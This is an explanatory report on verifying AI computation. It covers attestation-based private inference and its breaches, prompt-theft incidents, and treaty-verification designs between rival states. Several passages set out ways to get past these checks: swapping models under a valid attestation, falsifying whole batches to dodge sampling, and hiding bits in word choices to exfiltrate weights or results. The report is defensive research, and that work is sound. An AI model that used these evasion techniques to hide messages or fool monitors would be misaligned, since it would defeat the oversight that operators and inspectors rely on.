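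About 10,600 checks, including ten complete steps, would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Making the training exactly repeatable would cost more than the checks. The total overhead is 2% to 10%, so the upper end slightly exceeds the single-digit target.

Much of this system doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of repeatable training on a 7-billion-parameter Llama with eight H100 GPUs. The overhead rose from 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with 8,192, and longer texts could push it above the target. The estimates of proving overhead are calculated from assumed speeds. The GPUs' communication software doesn't use a stable public format, so there is no standard way yet to match the traffic between servers to the values the developer committed to.

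The design covers only the main training phase of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change, the riskiest. As of June 2026, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The team's first goal is a model with a million parameters. If they find a fundamental obstacle there, they will have to redesign the protocol.

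## Attestation: trusting the chip maker instead of the operator

Several companies already sell inference with hardware-generated evidence that covers every request. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the chip signs a statement about the software inside, and the customer's software checks that statement before sending a prompt. The customer has to trust the chip maker, but no longer has to take the provider's word for what is running.

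### How the check works

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the commercial form of this, which providers call private inference. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. As the protected machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software and adds the hash to a running total, the measurement.
2. The software inside creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside, can decrypt it.
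3. The customer's software sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the public key, using a key that the manufacturer placed in the chip.
4. The customer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the provider's published code.
5. If they match, it encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it.

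For three pieces of software $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, the measurement is $m_3$ in

$$m_1 = H(0, H(c_1)), \quad m_2 = H(m_1, H(c_2)), \quad m_3 = H(m_2, H(c_3)).$$

Changing one line of $c_2$ changes $m_2$ and therefore $m_3$. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report. The public key stops the provider from showing the customer a report from an honest machine while collecting the prompts on another. Some providers also keep their reports and code changes in public logs, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

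A buyer in the running example would check one report per connection, and that report would cover every request sent over it. A saboteur who wants to corrupt a single answer would therefore have to exploit a flaw in the measured software or break the chip's security, rather than hope that a random check misses it. Rounding differences don't matter because the buyer doesn't compare two runs.

### From the processor to the weights

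The processor's report covers the software that starts on the processor, but most of a language model's computation runs on GPUs. A GPU that supports attestation has its own key from its manufacturer and signs its own report, which covers its firmware and security settings. The software on the processor has to request that report, check it, and open an encrypted channel to the GPU. If the customer receives only the processor's report, somebody has to read the published code to confirm that it does not run if the GPU's report is missing or wrong. When a model is split across several GPUs, each GPU needs this check, and the data passing between them needs protection too.

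The weights are the easiest part to leave out of the measurement. They are in a separate file, 140 gigabytes for the 70B model at 16 bits, which the software loads after the machine has started. The measurement covers them only if the measured software hashes the file and compares the result with a value in its own measured settings. At a gigabyte per second, this takes a little over two minutes each time the server starts. If the settings give only a folder name, the provider can put the 8B model in that folder without changing the report. Hidden instructions, number formats and limits on prompt length also have to be in the measured settings, or the provider can change them freely.

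A correct hash at the start doesn't prove what the server is running a week later. SGLang, the serving program, has a control route for updating a model's weights while the server is running. Anyone who can reach that route could replace the model without changing the original measurement, unless the measured software blocks or records the change.

With a closed model, an attestation report can show that the provider is using the same model file as last month. The customer still needs the model's maker or an evaluator to say which model that file contains, as with a cryptographic proof.

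### Why attested inference is no longer slow

Intel's early TEEs were too slow for large models. They had about 128 megabytes of protected memory, roughly a thousandth of what the 70B model needs, and could not use a GPU.

Current systems run the ordinary model once, on a GPU, at its usual precision. Most of the extra work is encrypting data sent between the CPU and the GPU. The server sends the weights to the GPU once, when it starts. After that, each request in the running example sends only a few kilobytes of text, plus instructions for the GPU. Decoding moves far more data, 85.5 gigabytes per step in the H100 example, but that data moves between the GPU and its own memory. The H100 doesn't encrypt it because the memory is in the same package as the chip. The relative slowdown is largest for small models with few users, because each step is short and the fixed delays take up more of it.

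Phala, a company that sells only TEE-based inference, received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from the reseller OpenRouter in the month before November 11, 2026, according to Miller. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second per H100, proving that much traffic would take between 4,200 and 7,900 H100s. Some of Phala's traffic went through software with its protection switched off, so the total overstates the volume of protected service. But it still shows that a provider can sell private inference at ordinary commercial volumes, which nobody has done with proofs.

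### Keeping the prompt private

Attestation can also hide the prompt from the provider, unlike output checks and ordinary proofs of inference. Re-execution exposes the prompt to a second machine, and a provider that attaches a zero-knowledge proof still reads the prompt unless it also uses private computation. Companies have encrypted stored data and network traffic for years (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*), but a prompt normally sits unencrypted in memory while the model processes it.

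In a test published in November 2026, the security company Dragos measured how often other people read those prompts. It put canary tokens, planted secrets that raise an alarm when somebody uses them, in about two million prompts to AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings.

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test, which ran from July to November. Each prompt contained its own web links and login keys, so a used key identified the prompt that somebody had read. Some of the keys were for empty Amazon cloud accounts. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short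 windows in late October, including about 200 Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests, because the same servers were handling them.

Some leaks happened without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an account by the anoni.net community, describes a marketplace that passes each request to the cheapest reseller. A reseller who turned on logging could read and keep the prompts. One Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked to forbid data collection or storage.

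An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key. The Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had automatically visited links in some requests, and that it found no other sign of disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked. A provider that raised no alarm may still be stealing prompts, because a thief can read a prompt without opening the link or using the key.

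OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers, which it doesn't name, and withdrew the label "Zero Data Retention" from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. The label is a promise that the provider doesn't routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. It doesn't protect against an intruder who copies requests as they arrive.

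Output tests could not have found these leaks. Together.ai passed all of Gao and colleagues' output tests in 2024, and OpenRouter now links to a Together.ai notice about leaked prompts from June and July 2026.

### Who offers it

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice all advertise TEEs as their main difference from other providers. Miller estimates that TEE providers together process at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day. Larger companies are starting to adopt TEEs too. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added them to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export customers' data.

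OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers in November. *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026) describes it as an early test version with no published price. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), the service keeps prompts and answers encrypted inside attested hardware and is part of a wider package that OpenAI introduced on September 29. The package also automates safety reviews so that OpenAI's staff can complete them without seeing the content.

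Anthropic has published a white paper on confidential inference, but the service it announced in September works differently. According to 凤凰网, the service stores data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys, and sends warnings from automatic monitoring directly to the customer. This gives customers control over their stored data but doesn't by itself show them which code or model handled a prompt.

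### When the chip is sound and the service is not

Phala, whose business is private inference, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. Miller found that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. The attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. He thinks a properly used TEE would have stopped the theft. The case therefore supports checking the attestation report on every connection and sending nothing when the check fails. A customer who buys through a reseller often can't make this check, because the reseller's server makes the connection and reads the prompt first.

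NEAR AI's breach is harder to dismiss because the flaw was inside the protected area. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker got past NEAR AI's proxy, reached an SGLang control route that had no password, and ran malicious code. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests on that server on November 8, including those in confidential mode. The chip worked correctly, but a correct measurement only identifies the code, and this code had a vulnerability.

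Published code gives outsiders a chance to find such holes first, and teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, nearly found this one. It had reviewed dozens of the provider's software images. It noted in August that the control routes needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them, but it missed the flaw in the proxy and did not notice that one of the routes could run code.

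The connection to the customer can also have gaps. Venice passes encrypted prompts to other companies' TEEs, but the key for encrypting the answer is in an unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed this since March. He knows of only one professional audit of the software underneath these services, by the firm zkSecurity in 2025, and of no provider that pays outsiders to report flaws in it.

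### What the customer still has to trust

Even if the code is perfect, the customer depends on the manufacturer to keep its signing keys secret and to put genuine keys only in genuine chips. Anyone who obtained such a key could sign a report for any software, even on an unprotected machine. The chip's firmware also must be free of serious flaws, because it takes the measurements and enforces the separation. Customers can reject chips with outdated firmware, but only after someone has found the flaw and the manufacturer has announced it.

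The last requirement is physical protection of the machine. An attestation report identifies the chip but can't show who has physical access to it. Researchers have published physical attacks that break the protection on server chips from both Intel and AMD (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company may accept this risk, because it mainly fears hackers and careless employees and expects the cloud company to keep strangers out of the building. Keeping strangers out doesn't help a buyer who suspects the operator, because the operator owns the machine, can work on it unobserved for months, and can practise on identical chips bought elsewhere.

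An operator who breaks the chip's protection and can forge reports can also serve the 8B model for all million requests, and every signature check will pass. Buyers of open models can limit this risk by adding spot-checks, but an operator who corrupts only one important answer would probably escape both the signature check and the spot-checks.

Trusting the manufacturer is a problem when the customer is a government. Rival states would not base a treaty on one vendor's chips, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification built into AI chips.

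## Compute governance: checking the workloads of a rival

In July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. They warned that the world lacked the tools to do this, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

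Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), their agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, while two other proposals put the ban at $10^{27}$, a thousand times higher. A country that kept such a rule while its rival secretly broke it could fall behind, so neither is likely to sign without a way to check the other.

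Cankaya describes other rules that states might want, such as requiring approval for every model before anyone uses it, even inside the company that made it, or banning AI for covert influence campaigns. Totals such as the number of training operations reveal little about whether a state follows these rules. A chip running an approved model does the same arithmetic whether the model is serving a banned purpose or answering homework questions. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each pass through a model.

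The methods that deter a dishonest seller work poorly on a state. If a government expects a secret project to bring a lasting military advantage, it is hard to name a deposit large enough to deter it, or a body that could confiscate the money. A treaty partner can't switch to a different rival the way customers can leave a dishonest provider. The operator of the data centres also has to protect its models' weights and its customers' prompts from the inspectors.

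### From capture to disclosure

Cankaya published a design for this situation in June 2026. It builds on the idea of hashing all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, and it has seven steps:

1. The two sides draw a boundary around a group of servers, for example a few hundred AI chips that serve a model together. The inspectors attach a network tap, a device that copies traffic, to each cable that crosses the boundary.
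2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets. It has no programmable software and doesn't interpret the contents.
3. Both sides receive the hashes. The operator stores the traffic and recomputes the hashes from its own copy, to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else.
4. The operator writes a manifest, a list of what it claims the hashes stand for, such as an answer to a prompt or a file download.
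5. At any later time, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching traffic into a sealed computing environment inside its own building.
6. Computers in that environment check the traffic against the hashes, re-run the declared computation and look for violations of the treaty.
7. If the computers agree, they release a short result in a format that both sides accepted in advance.

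Suppose the inspectors choose a hash that covers an answer from the 70B model. If the computers find no violation, the inspectors learn only that this hash passed. If the computers find one, they can release the hashes of the suspicious data, and the two sides then have to decide how much more to reveal.

Nuclear inspectors have worked in a similar way. Cankaya cites TRIS, a system that analyses the radiation from a warhead in isolation, and CIVET, which gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. Network taps are ordinary products. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network.

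The design suits inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model by itself, so the traffic across its boundary is mostly text and files. In a large training run, far more chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the boundary would have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample much faster connections. Engineers are still testing whether they can tap those connections reliably.

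Some rules are easier to check than others. A computer can compare a model's hash with a list of approved models, but deciding whether a conversation was part of an influence campaign takes judgement. Cankaya suggests giving this job to AI inspectors inside the sealed environment. Such inspectors would need testing against text written to mislead them. However, they can recheck old records when better software becomes available, and a cheat can't know in advance what that software will detect.

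### A system without a shared trusted chip

Cankaya advises against trying to build a processor that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

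In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computer, and both sides inspect the simple optical parts that connect the computers. The simplest is a splitter, made of glass fibres fused together so that light from one cable continues into two. It contains no electronics that could hide a program.

The sealed environment has at least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their outputs match. If the inspectors' computer added part of a customer's prompt to its output, that output would not match the other two and would not leave. The computer could also encode secrets in the timing or strength of its light pulses. The operator's equipment therefore receives each signal and sends it on with fresh timing, and a splitter returns a copy to the inspectors' computer, which checks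 that the message is unchanged.

The inspectors can still leak a small amount of data by programming their computer to disagree on purpose. The resulting silence reveals one bit, such as whether a certain word appears in the data. At one bit per fault, stealing a 128-bit encryption key would take 128 faults. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults, above which they investigate.

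### One trusted device and one untrusted one

A computer simple enough to trust can't run a large model quickly, and a modern AI chip is too complex to trust, so Cankaya divides the work between a trusted device and a fast, untrusted one. The trusted device sends the untrusted device only the inputs and withholds the operator's claimed output. The untrusted device runs the model and returns its result, which the trusted device compares with the claim.

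Suppose the operator declares that the 70B model produced an answer that came from the 8B model. The untrusted device receives the 70B model's weights, the prompt and the settings, but not the claimed output, which it could otherwise copy. It therefore has to compute a result, and an honest computation exposes the false claim.

The operator could try to get around this by hiding the claimed output in the inputs, for instance in a meaningless string at the end of a file. One remedy is to have a trusted device replay the request first, on slower hardware with different rounding. The replay shows whether the claim is roughly right and leaves only tiny differences for the untrusted device to settle. The operator could also build an untrusted device with a hidden copy of the 8B model, so that the device makes the same substitution and its output matches. The inspectors should therefore choose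 their own device, which Cankaya's design allows because each side has its own pair.

### Does exact replay burden every workload?

In the paper on bit-exact verification, Cankaya argues that operators can keep their normal kernels and still allow exact replay if they record the conditions of each run. Without those records, exact replay seems to require slower software, such as batch-invariant kernels, for all of an operator's work, even though inspectors check very little of it.

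Inspectors can learn more from normal kernels than from batch-invariant ones. If a server adds an undeclared request to a batch, the rounding of the declared answers may change, and a replay with the declared batch size will then fail to reproduce them. Batch-invariant kernels would prevent this change and so hide the extra request. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the inspectors want to check.

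The clue is not reliable, though. In Cankaya's tests, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave identical results during decoding. In prefill, batch size had no effect on the results for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. An operator that knew these patterns could add hidden requests where they would not change the results.

The replay itself takes little equipment. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and a daily sample of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each. Re-running the sample takes about $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, enough to occupy about three server processors all day. Imitating a GPU's rounding would raise the number of processors to 30 or more. If the operator misreports 0.1% of its requests, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

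That figure assumes the false requests are scattered at random. Cankaya's sample is 50 batches of 64 requests, so an operator that falsified whole batches would face only 50 independent checks. The chance of catching it would fall to about 5%, unless the inspectors drew each request from a different batch.

Training takes more work to verify because some common backpropagation kernels add numbers in an unpredictable order, and recording the conditions isn't enough to repeat a step exactly. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya reports that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

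### Messages hidden in ordinary answers

Taps can record every answer that leaves a data centre and still miss a message hidden in the choice of words. A server could use "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, and a partner outside could read the bits. An operator might use this to send out the results of forbidden work.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much information can escape in this way. They had a different crime in mind, in which an attacker takes over a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights in its answers to customers. The defence is a seeded replay, as in DiFR, which gives the attacker a choice only where rounding leaves more than one acceptable token. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens that the checker would accept at position $t$, then

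$$\text{hidden bits} \le \sum_t \log_2 |A_t|.$$

A free choice among 128,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, so an unchecked answer of 1,000 tokens could carry 17,000 bits. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, only about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible option. If 20 of the 1,000 tokens each have two plausible options, the checked answer can carry only 20 bits.

Honest servers sometimes produce tokens that the checker scores as very unlikely. About 0.1% of the honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B got the worst possible score. Rejecting all such tokens would cause too many false alarms, so the checker applies a second test. If an unlikely token is among, say, the eight that the model scored highest before sampling, the checker classifies it as suspicious but not dangerous, because a choice among eight tokens can carry at most three bits of information.

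The researchers tested four models with 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they reduced the information that could escape to less than 0.5%, so an attacker who could have stolen a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as $10^{-2}$ in one place and $10^{-2}$% in another, a hundredfold difference.

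A limit that protects weights may not be strict enough for a treaty. The 200-day estimate assumes that the server sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, so a 0.5% limit still allows five gigabytes a day. This is very little for someone stealing a model, but it is enough for more than a billion tokens of English text, which could easily include the results of a secret research project. A real attacker would probably achieve less, since the limit is a worst case. Exact replay would be safer because it would leave the server almost no choice of words.

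Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the logs are accurate, that the checking server is trustworthy, and that data cannot leave the building by any other route. Under a treaty, the inspected party keeps the logs, so inspectors need the taps and the sealed environment to make the first two assumptions reasonable. Someone other than the operator also has to supply the seed. Otherwise, the operator could try many seeds until a correctly computed answer happened to contain its message.

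Signals can also leave the building by radio, sound or power line, and blocking these routes is a separate engineering problem. Cankaya thinks filters and jammers could realistically hold such channels below about a kilobit per second, but not eliminate them. At that speed, smuggling in the 70B model's 140 gigabytes would take about 35 years. Smuggling out text would be much easier, at up to 11 megabytes a day.

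### Deterring a state, and telling a fault from a violation

Cankaya's design relies on the operator being a covert adversary. An open attacker can keep trying until something works, but a state that wants to remain in the treaty has to escape detection every time. The defender can therefore combine several imperfect methods. Three independent methods that each detect 20% of attempts together detect about 49%.

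Real verification methods may not be independent, and a state that practices on a replica can wait to cheat until it finds a trick that defeats every layer at once. It would also have to make the monitoring equipment keep sending convincing hashes and results, because inspectors would notice if these stopped arriving.

Deterrence may also weaken over time. A state that has finished a secret project and gained its advantage may no longer care whether anyone finds out. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors detect a violation, although deterrence depends on the response a state expects.

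Before anyone responds to a failed check, the two sides must decide whether a violation or a fault caused it. Cankaya's design distinguishes three outcomes. If the operator can't produce the traffic behind a hash, it has failed the check. If a replay gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical problem. If the outputs of the computers in the sealed environment don't match, the computers release nothing, and the mismatch has to be explained.

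Some faults, such as silent hardware errors, are too rare to explain many failures. The large operator in Cankaya's example has 200,000 GPUs and serves 17 billion requests a day. If its hardware silently corrupts a result once every 10,000 GPU-hours, the highest rate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider, it will have 480 such errors a day. Even if each error spoiled a whole batch of 64 answers, a daily sample of 3,000 requests would include a spoiled answer only about once in six months. Stray hardware errors would therefore not be a very convincing explanation for two failures in a week.

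Mistakes in the records are a better excuse. If a technician enters the wrong software version, every replay from that server may fail, and a dishonest operator could do the same on purpose. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of error or malice. He cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. He does not say what the investigations would involve, because that is partly a political question, so the design still lacks a procedure that deterrence depends on.

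A random sample of a fixed size also allows more false requests to go undetected in a larger fleet. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass, the inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of requests are false, whether the operator serves a million requests or a billion. For an operator that serves 17 billion requests a day, that still allows up to 17 million false ones a day. Zero-knowledge proofs, Cankaya's alternative to the sealed environment, have the same limitation.

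### Idle chips and undeclared work

Inspectors also need evidence about spare capacity, which correct answers can't provide. Resource accounting compares the declared work with what the machines could have done. In the H100 example, a pair of chips takes 12.75 milliseconds to produce one token for each of 64 users, or about 18 million tokens an hour. If the operator declares 12 million tokens for one hour, a third of that hour is unexplained. The reason may be innocent, such as low demand or inefficient software. An exact replay helps because it confirms the batch sizes and kernels, and therefore roughly how long the work should have taken. Cankaya's overview only sketches resource accounting and refers readers to work by others that is not yet published.

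How much the unexplained time matters depends on the treaty's limits. A site with a thousand H100s and 20,000 unexplained chip-hours in a month could do about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations in that time, assuming that each chip manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. That is 3% of the training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. An operator could reach the limit in about three years with one such site, or in a month with 35 if it could combine their work.

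Memory checks test whether a machine has room for an undeclared model. The inspectors' equipment fills the free memory with random data and then reads back pieces of it from unpredictable positions. A server that had overwritten the data would have to fetch it from elsewhere, which takes longer. Reading local memory takes about 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. If the random data and the declared files fill all but ten gigabytes of the memory, the machine can't also hold the 70B model.

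Filling the memory of a few hundred chips takes tens of minutes, and filling their disks takes hours, so inspectors could do this only occasionally. The same method can erase a machine before it switches jobs. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used timing to tell one server's memory from another's within a data centre, so the method is less mature than the network taps.

Sensors that measure power use or other physical signals provide a rougher check. They might distinguish training from inference, or show that supposedly idle chips are busy, without recording any text. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting in May, describes this lack of detail as an advantage between states that fear losing secrets. It also describes outside measurements as harder for an operator to manipulate than reports from chips the operator controls. However, a power meter can't show whether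 an approved model is doing forbidden work.

### Sites outside the inspection system

A state could also do its forbidden work in a building that no inspector knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks for inspectors: preventing violations at known sites, making sure that new chips go only to such sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the last task to fail first as the computing power needed for dangerous AI decreases.

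Koopmanschap and Barten consider new chips the easier problem because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and in the worst case governments could stop production. They think secret factories for leading AI chips will remain infeasible in the coming years.

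The locations of many AI chips already in use are uncertain. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It had located the data centres for only 15% of the total, but it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that better information would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

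Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about ten megawatts and usually has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images missed four data centres, all below ten megawatts. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with estimates of how long each site would need to reach two proposed training limits, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

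| Hidden site | What outsiders might notice | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations | Time to reach $10^{27}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9 to 10 months | About 800 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 1 month | About 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months |

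A limit of $10^{24}$ is very hard to enforce against hidden sites, because a cluster that looks like a hospital from above could exceed it in a month. At $10^{27}$, inspectors mainly have to find sites with tens of thousands of chips. But a higher limit permits more powerful models, and more efficient training methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

These estimates assume that nobody disguises the site. A state could put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out. They acknowledge that their satellite figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Whistleblowers, sales records and interviews with staff could also help, but a smaller site has fewer employees who might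 talk.

### Where the assessments disagree

Three reports from 2025 cover the whole problem, and all of them combine technical checks with inspections and intelligence. The first, by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The second, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Scher and Thiergart, lists up to a hundred measures. The third is *Verification for International AI Governance*, from Oxford, by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

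Koopmanschap and Barten recorded which measures each report includes. All three reports include on-site inspectors, satellite images, features built into chips and cryptographic proofs of training. The table shows some of the differences.

| Measure | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running declared work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switches that disable chips | No | No | Yes |
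| Inspecting chip factories | No | Yes | Yes |
| Looking for hidden sites by their power use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intercepting communications | Yes | No | Yes |

The reports differ in scope, so a measure missing from one was not necessarily rejected. But Scher and Thiergart do disagree with Cankaya about what to rely on. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, so states with enough political will could start with inspectors in data centres. Cankaya wants to replace manual inspection wherever possible, because inspectors might steal secrets and couldn't review millions of requests a day. His design still needs people to guard the buildings and check the cables.

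Baker and colleagues treat chip features as one layer among six, while Cankaya would avoid depending on them. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites than either, arguing that inspectors can always cut the power if other methods leave too much doubt. Cutting the power would stop a violation, but a state is unlikely to accept frequent shutdowns. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

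Their timelines also differ, partly because they cover different stages of the work. Cankaya wants a system that, once the research and testing are done, states can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, at less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the hardware. Security built into new AI chips would take years to arrive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to need about three years just for a prototype of their training proofs. Baker and colleagues caution that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies in their six layers.

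Better verification also can't show that a treaty has the right rules. Even if inspectors confirm that every training run stayed below a limit, a developer might still produce a dangerous model within it.

### What exists in December 2026

Researchers have begun to build parts of these systems, but no international agreement uses them yet. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two projects from the summer of 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and is also working on memory erasure and power analysis. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

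Both companies have an interest in this technology's success, and a rack is far smaller than a data centre. The attacks on Lucid's site may be more informative than a demonstration that the equipment works when nobody interferes with it. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the May workshop, and FAR.AI acknowledges in its account that many of the approaches they discussed were not ready for use at scale.

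Some components of Cankaya's design also don't exist yet. The taps need a filter that removes hidden signals from packet headers and timing. The most advanced one Cankaya knows of runs on a reprogrammable switch, which would be risky in a treaty because someone could change its software. Nobody has built a version with fixed circuits. Cankaya describes the whole design as a draft that needs criticism on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

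Chinese and Western researchers are working on this question together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It describes the methods as varying in maturity and calls for more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. It also considers how the two countries could develop equipment that both would trust. This matters because a state is unlikely to let a rival install devices in its data centres unless it has helped to design them and test them against attack.
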